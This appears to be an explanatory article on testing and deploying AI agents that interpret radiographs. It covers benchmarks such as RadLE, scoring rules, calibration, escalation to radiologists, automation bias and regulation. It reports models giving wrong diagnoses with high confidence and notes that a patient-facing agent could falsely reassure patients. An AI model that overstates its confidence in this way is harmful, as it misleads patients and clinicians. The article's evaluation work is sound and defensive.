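Even if a pipeline makes no serious error in n cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 3/n, so 300 cases without one are compatible with one serious error per 100 patients.

Two radiologists should read each image without seeing the agent's output, and a third should settle their disagreements. The results should include how often the first two agreed, since we can hardly expect an agent to agree with them more often than that.

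The next step is to run the same cases under several conditions. In this invented example, the test includes 200 patients. For 50 of them, the developer printed the radiograph and photographed it with a phone, so the original file is available for comparison. The table shows the average number of correct answers over three runs.

| Condition | Hospital files (150) | Phone photos (50) | All (200) |
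|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pipeline | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| With a correctly prepared original image | 128 | 40 | 168 |
| With the radiologists' findings as text | 143 | 47 | 190 |

The whole pipeline is right 70% of the time. Of its 60 errors, 28 disappear when the image is prepared correctly, and another 22 disappear when the language model is also given correct findings. The language model causes the remaining 10. Image preparation is the largest source of errors overall, but 26 of its 28 errors come from phone photos. For hospital files, the vision tool is the largest source, with 15 of 24 errors. The developer could ask patients for the original file instead of a photo and spend the remaining effort on a better vision tool.

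The oracle text has to resemble what a very good tool could return, so the radiologists should record their observations without the final diagnosis. Otherwise the text will reveal the diagnosis, as the expert summaries in MedThinkVQA probably did. Another run with altered reference findings, for example with left and right swapped in 20 cases, shows whether the agent notices a wrong description. The fixed answer and the run without an image provide the lower limit.

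Results by disease need the same breakdown, with the interval next to each figure. If the agent finds nine of only 12 pneumothoraxes in the test, its sensitivity is 75%, but the interval runs from 47% to 91%. At the 5% level, about one in 20 such subgroups will look unusually good or bad by chance, so a surprising result for one disease or scanner is a reason to collect more of those cases.

A change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the conversion software can shift any of these numbers, and some providers update their models without the hospital doing anything. The developer should therefore keep the cases and rerun the test after each change. It also helps to set aside some cases that nobody uses while improving the system, because a prompt adjusted 30 times to fit the same 200 patients will do better on them than on the next 200.

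## Deciding when a radiologist must check

Once the woman's agent has the description of the radiograph and the copy of the March report, it has to decide whether to answer her or pass the question to a radiologist. The decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much a wrong answer would harm her.

### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measures the gap between chatbots and radiologists on hard cases. It uses 50 images (24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 radiographs), each with one diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models named a single diagnosis per image. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The researchers ran each model three times through its public website, as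 a patient would use it.

| Reader | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

Two months later the lab tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases. It scored 51% through Google's website and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface, according to the lab's update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). It recognised a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for one section of bowel sliding into the next.

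The claim in that title is less certain than it looks. The original paper reports 45% overall for the trainees, but its separate figures of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs average 56% over the 50 images. If the separate figures are right, Gemini 3 Pro only matched the trainees.

The lab also chose difficult cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models read ordinary scans. Morton reports in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* that the best model in an August 2025 study was on par with expert radiologists on the Radiological Society of North America's Case of the Day questions.

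The prompt in the first version of RadLE asked for one diagnosis and did not allow any statement of uncertainty, so the test could not measure whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. The second version, from July 2026, has 200 cases and allows the answer "I don't know". For any other answer, the reader also states a confidence from 0 to 4. Confident answers earn the most points when right and lose the most when wrong.

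The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy and came close to the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a person, so a developer who picked a model by accuracy alone would not get the one best at this. Open-weight and specialised medical models tried to answer almost everything and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have come out since.

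### The rule behind the score

Suvrankar Datta, who leads the project, explained the scoring on ReachMD, a broadcaster for doctors. The score for a case is the stated confidence, c, multiplied by +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. "I don't know" earns zero. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then

```
expected score = p × c − (1 − p) × c = c × (2p − 1)
```

Answering gains points on average only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is more than one half. A reader who is 40% sure loses points on average by answering, and should write "I don't know".

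Under this formula, the expected score rises with c whenever p is above one half, so the best strategy is then to claim full confidence. A reader who is 60% sure earns 0.4 points on average by claiming a confidence of 2 and 0.8 by claiming 4. The rule penalizes guessing, but it doesn't reward a reader for distinguishing "fairly sure" from "certain".

The maximum of 2,000 is ten points per case, so the published index must scale the confidence levels in some way. If a fully confident answer adds ten points when right and subtracts ten when wrong, a reader who was fully confident on every case would need to get 75% right to reach 988.7 and 69% right to reach 758.

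In a clinic, a wrong answer usually costs more than a right one earns, and passing a case on has a cost too. Call the gain from a right answer G, the loss from a wrong one L and the cost of passing the case on H. Answering is better if p × G − (1 − p) × L is greater than −H, which means

```
p > (L − H) / (G + L)
```

| Gain, right answer | Loss, wrong answer | Cost of passing on | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
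|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 70% |

The tool from the first section was right in 73% of the cases where it mentioned an effusion and 93% of those where it didn't. If a wrong answer loses five times as many points as a right one earns, the agent may report "no effusion" but should send "effusion" to a radiologist. In practice, a missed effusion and a false one aren't equally serious. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a test of medical triage, deducts 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a harmless one. If q is the chance that a case is serious, escalating loses fewer points on average whenever 7q is more than 1 − q, so a model should escalate when q is above 12.5%.

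When a radiologist must check also depends on the country, because passing a case on is harder where radiologists are scarce. Datta reports that India has about 19 radiologists per million people and argues that a village without a trained doctor may be better off with an autonomous chatbot than with no medical advice. In the formula, H is large for such a village, so the threshold is lower.

### Calibration and discrimination

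The rule needs a value for p, and the easiest source is the model's own stated confidence. A model is calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and is right 42 times, or 70%. On the other 40 it states 60% and is right 22 times, or 55%. The gaps between stated confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 points. Their average, weighted by the number of questions, is 14 points, which is called the expected calibration error.

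The tool could reduce this error to zero by stating 64% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer, but then its confidence would not show which answers to check. Giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones is a separate ability called discrimination. Researchers measure it with the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

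Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small VLMs to state more realistic confidence. They made four versions of each training question: the original, one with a black image, one with different wrong options in a new order, and one with both changes. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. A model that got 8 of 10 right with the image and 3 of 10 with the black one would learn to state 80% confidence in the first case and 30% in the second, so its confidence should fall when the image is missing.

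The training penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. Unlike the RadLE rule, it favours honesty. If the model got 6 of 10 answers right, the penalty is 0 for stating 60% and 0.16 for stating 100%. A second term pulls confidence towards 50% unless the evidence supports a different value, and a third keeps the model's answers from drifting. The table shows the results for MedGemma 4B trained on OmniMedVQA questions.

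| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Calibration error, before and after | Area under the curve, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% | 14.6 / 18.4 points | 0.63 / 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 44.5 / 9.7 points | 0.53 / 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 65.6 / 18.4 points | 0.49 / 0.51 |

Averaged over the three sets, calibration error fell by 63%, though it rose slightly on OmniMedVQA, where discrimination improved the most. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the trained model no longer reports high confidence, but its confidence still can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The other methods that Senoglu and colleagues tried couldn't separate them on that set either. The only sensible threshold for such questions is therefore one that sends them all to a radiologist.

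Larger comparisons show the same weakness. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 VLMs and 1,680 questions about medical images. Some methods used the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and others measured how much its answers varied over ten repeats of the same question. The most useful signal was usually the probability of the chosen option, but its area under the curve was only 0.49 to 0.72. The estimates were worst where the models were least accurate and a clinic would most need them.

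Fazla and colleagues then replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, while the uncertainty barely changed. A radiology agent faces this situation whenever the patient has a disease not on its classifier's list, and a low uncertainty score does not protect against the resulting errors. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and half have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

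### How many answers can go out unchecked

A system that can decline to answer makes two kinds of error. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) measures them as the false-answer rate, the share of unanswerable questions a model answers, and the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions it declines. A developer has to report both, because a model that declines every question has a false-answer rate of zero.

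Having a radiologist check the few scans a model is least certain about can catch many of its errors. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two classifiers for brain tumour MRI were right on about 96.3% of all scans. When the 5% they were least certain about were set aside, accuracy on the rest rose to about 98%. That means roughly 37 errors in every 1,000 scans, with about 18 of them among the 50 set aside. A radiologist checking those 50 would find an error in more than one in three, compared with one in 27 overall, but the other 19 errors would go unchecked. The scans all came from the same kind of data as the training set, so the results don't show how well this works on a blurred phone photograph or an unusual tumour.

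A confidence threshold chosen on one set of cases may not hold on another. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, asked how many answers a hospital could accept without review if it wanted a statistical guarantee that at most 20% of them were wrong. They used five open-weight VLMs and nine confidence measures. To get the guarantee, the hospital tries each threshold on questions whose answers it has already checked, and keeps the loosest one whose error rate stays under the limit after adding a margin for chance.

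On SLAKE, the set of simpler questions about radiological images, a hospital using the best confidence measure could accept 11.5% of the answers without a radiologist's check when one threshold had to serve all five models. For each of the three most accurate models alone, it could accept 48% to 55%. Training a confidence measure on half of 1,000 checked questions and setting the threshold with the other half raised the share for all five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. No method could guarantee an error rate of 5% for any of the answers.

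Supporting an error limit of 5% takes about 60 accepted test answers even if none of them are wrong, and every error raises that number. Simpler rules need less work but fail often. Accepting every answer with a confidence above 0.8 exceeded the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 cases where the rule accepted any answers. Even 20% is a loose limit for a clinic, since it allows one in five unchecked answers to be wrong.

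### Telling the agent when to hand over

In an agent, one program reads the image and a separate model decides what to do, so the first must pass its uncertainty to the second. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) tested how to do this in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*. Their chest X-ray classifier, trained on 137,593 radiographs, scores eight findings. To measure its uncertainty, they ran it 30 times on each image, switching off a random 10% of the signals inside the network each time. If the scores vary a lot between runs, the classifier has not learned that kind of image well, even when its usual score is close to 0 or 1.

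An agent then received the results for 500 patients in four formats. Each format was based on either the classifier's score alone or the score with the uncertainty, shown either as raw numbers or as a yes-or-no flag for whether the classifier's reading was likely to be wrong. For each finding, the agent either answered or escalated, for example by requesting a second reading from a radiologist.

The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when it received the score and the uncertainty as raw numbers, and 79% when it received the same information as a flag. On the less reliable half of the findings, the share in which the agent committed to a wrong answer fell from 8.5% to 2.7% with the flag. The format mattered more than adding the uncertainty, because a flag based on the score alone also raised the share of errors caught by 11 points.

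The record that the woman's vision tool returns includes a score of 0.72 and a track record of 40 out of 55, which are useful to a person reviewing the case. The software should also decide whether a radiologist must check and add a line such as "review: required". The agent still needs an instruction to obey that line.

The drawback is that the agent escalated more of the less reliable half of the findings, 84% with the flag compared with 66% without it. That half alone would send 42% of all findings to a person. Hauke and colleagues used radiographs from one hospital and took the agent's decisions from a form it filled in. No doctors judged whether the escalations made sense.

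### What readers do with wrong advice

Sending a case to a radiologist helps only if the radiologist can overrule the model. Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital tested this in the ten-reader chest study that used GPT-5 and GPT-4o, according to AuntMinnie. The readers saw 100 cases, each with a model's diagnosis and reasons.

Better explanations made readers more likely to accept the model's diagnosis, whether or not it was right. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour in the chest wall as a synovial sarcoma. It supported this with a detailed description of the scan, which the researchers rated 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of the five readers had the wrong diagnosis at first, but a good explanation from the model led all five to the correct one, a fungal lung infection.

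Readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the reasons given for it were of higher quality (odds ratio 1.71), and less likely when they had more expertise (odds ratio 0.54). If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, these ratios correspond to accepting about 42% and 19%. The least expert readers, who most need help, are therefore the most likely to accept wrong suggestions.

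The number of errors that remain after human review is easy to underestimate. Suppose a pipeline misreads 100 of 1,000 radiographs and flags 79 of those for review. If the radiologist accepts 30% of the flagged misreadings, 24 errors get through, along with the 21 that were never flagged, so 45 of the 100 errors reach patients. A more careful radiologist who accepts only 10% would reduce this to 29.

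Datta describes two workflows that can lead to this kind of trust. In India, where residents may report 100 to 200 scans a day, the software writes a draft and the resident corrects it. After a while the resident stops checking. In Japan, the software looks at the scan after the radiologist has written a report and points out places to look again. The radiologist may then read less carefully and miss a finding that the software also misses. Still, this order gives the patient one reading done before the radiologist sees the software's findings.

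Doctors who rely on AI can also lose skills. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. Without the tool, their detection rate for precancerous growths dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also lists loss of skills as an effect of these tools and describes trainees as especially vulnerable.

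Topol and the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argue that radiologists and AI should have clearly separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Rajpurkar describes the current situation as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles could also save time, which shared roles often fail to do. In a January 2026 position paper from the Royal College of Radiologists, 56% of UK radiology departments reported that AI had no effect on their workload.

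For findings where an error does the most harm, it is probably safest for the radiologist to look at the image and write down a reading before seeing the software's. This takes longer, so a department might do it only for those findings and a random sample of the rest. The sample also shows how often people accept wrong drafts.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients have no such training and often no second reading. Datta says they go home, photograph a scan and ask a chatbot for the diagnosis, often from a single image. A single image is a poor basis for diagnosis by any reader. In the *XGLASS* experiments, a random slice of a chest CT showed the finding in question about one time in ten, and a patient can't know which slice to photograph.

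A reassuring answer is the most dangerous kind, because a patient who reads from a chatbot that a scan is normal may decide not to see a doctor, or may disbelieve a doctor who disagrees. A false alarm causes worry and an unnecessary appointment, but someone then looks at the scan. A patient-facing agent should therefore never write that everything is fine when no radiologist has reported on the image.

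Explaining a report that a radiologist has already signed is much safer, because the agent doesn't have to interpret the image. *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs*, from Sohn Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a March 2026 survey on model-written summaries of lung cancer screening reports. The lab takes the survey as early evidence that such summaries help patients understand their results, but the survey asked people how well they thought they understood and didn't test their understanding.

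The woman's agent has one signed report and one unreported image, so it should treat them differently. It could write:

> Your March report describes a small amount of fluid on the left. A program that read today's X-ray also reported some fluid there, but about one in four such reports is wrong. It can't tell whether the amount has changed. A radiologist needs to compare the two X-rays. If you are short of breath or have chest pain or a fever, you should contact a doctor today without waiting for that comparison.

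The last sentence is there because her symptoms can make the case urgent whatever the image shows.

### Rules in the US and the EU

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises doctors from medical device rules, but not software intended to analyse medical images. A company therefore normally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a vision tool for diagnosing radiographs. Datta says the FDA at first cleared algorithms only for triage, which moves urgent scans up the list, and is now starting to clear ones that write reports and make diagnoses.

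Whether a product legally counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for diagnosis can therefore describe a patient's radiograph without FDA review for that purpose. A hospital that builds such a chatbot into its diagnostic pipeline can't rely on another product's clearance. Datta wants regulators to set a minimum standard that any model must pass before it gives diagnoses, but doubts that they feel the urgency.

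The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties after the sale. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Global approaches to AI in radiology*, the providers of a tool have to monitor it and act on the results. Deployers, meaning both hospitals and the individual professionals they employ, have to log their use, report on the tool's performance and notify serious incidents.

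An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which gives hospitals some time to prepare, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. This kind of pipeline needs logs of the image, the tool output and the reviewer anyway, and these would cover much of what the Act requires of deployers.

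An approved tool has worked somewhere, but it may not work on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. A commentary on pslhub, a patient-safety website, makes this point and praises the American College of Radiology's new practice parameter for imaging AI for addressing whether a tool keeps working locally over time. Datta recommends a local trial before signing any large contract, because models that lead a ranking in one Indian state have done poorly in another.

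### Uses by risk

The table lists common uses from lowest to highest risk, assuming that the developer has run the local tests and that the software stops when an image is missing, unreadable or from the wrong patient.

| Use | Main danger | Check before anyone acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining terms in a signed digital report | The explanation makes a finding sound milder or worse | The agent shows the original sentence next to its explanation, and the patient's doctor answers questions about treatment |
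| Copying a photographed report | A lost "no", a swapped side or a misplaced decimal point | The person holding the page compares the key lines, and code checks the numbers against their ranges |
| Sorting scans by urgency | An emergency ends up at the bottom of the list | A radiologist still reads every scan within a fixed time, and the department counts urgent cases the software ranked low |
| Second look after the radiologist's own reading | False alarms, and less careful first readings | The radiologist decides on every alert, and the department tracks how often first readings miss something |
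| Measuring a structure | A wrong outline or an unsuitable view | A person looks at the lines drawn on the image, and code compares the value with its limit |
| Drafting a report for a radiologist to sign | The radiologist accepts a plausible error | The radiologist reads the image before the draft, at least for dangerous findings, and a colleague rereads a random sample without the draft |
| Comparing a new scan with an earlier one | "Unchanged" from two matching words | A radiologist views both images side by side |
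| Telling a patient what an unreported scan shows | False reassurance | A radiologist reads the scan before the patient receives a conclusion, and the agent gives advice on urgent symptoms without waiting |
| Deciding on an urgent procedure, such as a chest drain | Treatment on the wrong side or without need | The treating doctor examines the patient and the image in person, with a radiologist if time allows |
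| Issuing a final report without human review | Nobody catches the errors described above | No general-purpose agent here has evidence that supports this use; a narrow task would need a local trial, an error limit with a statistical guarantee and continued sampling by radiologists |
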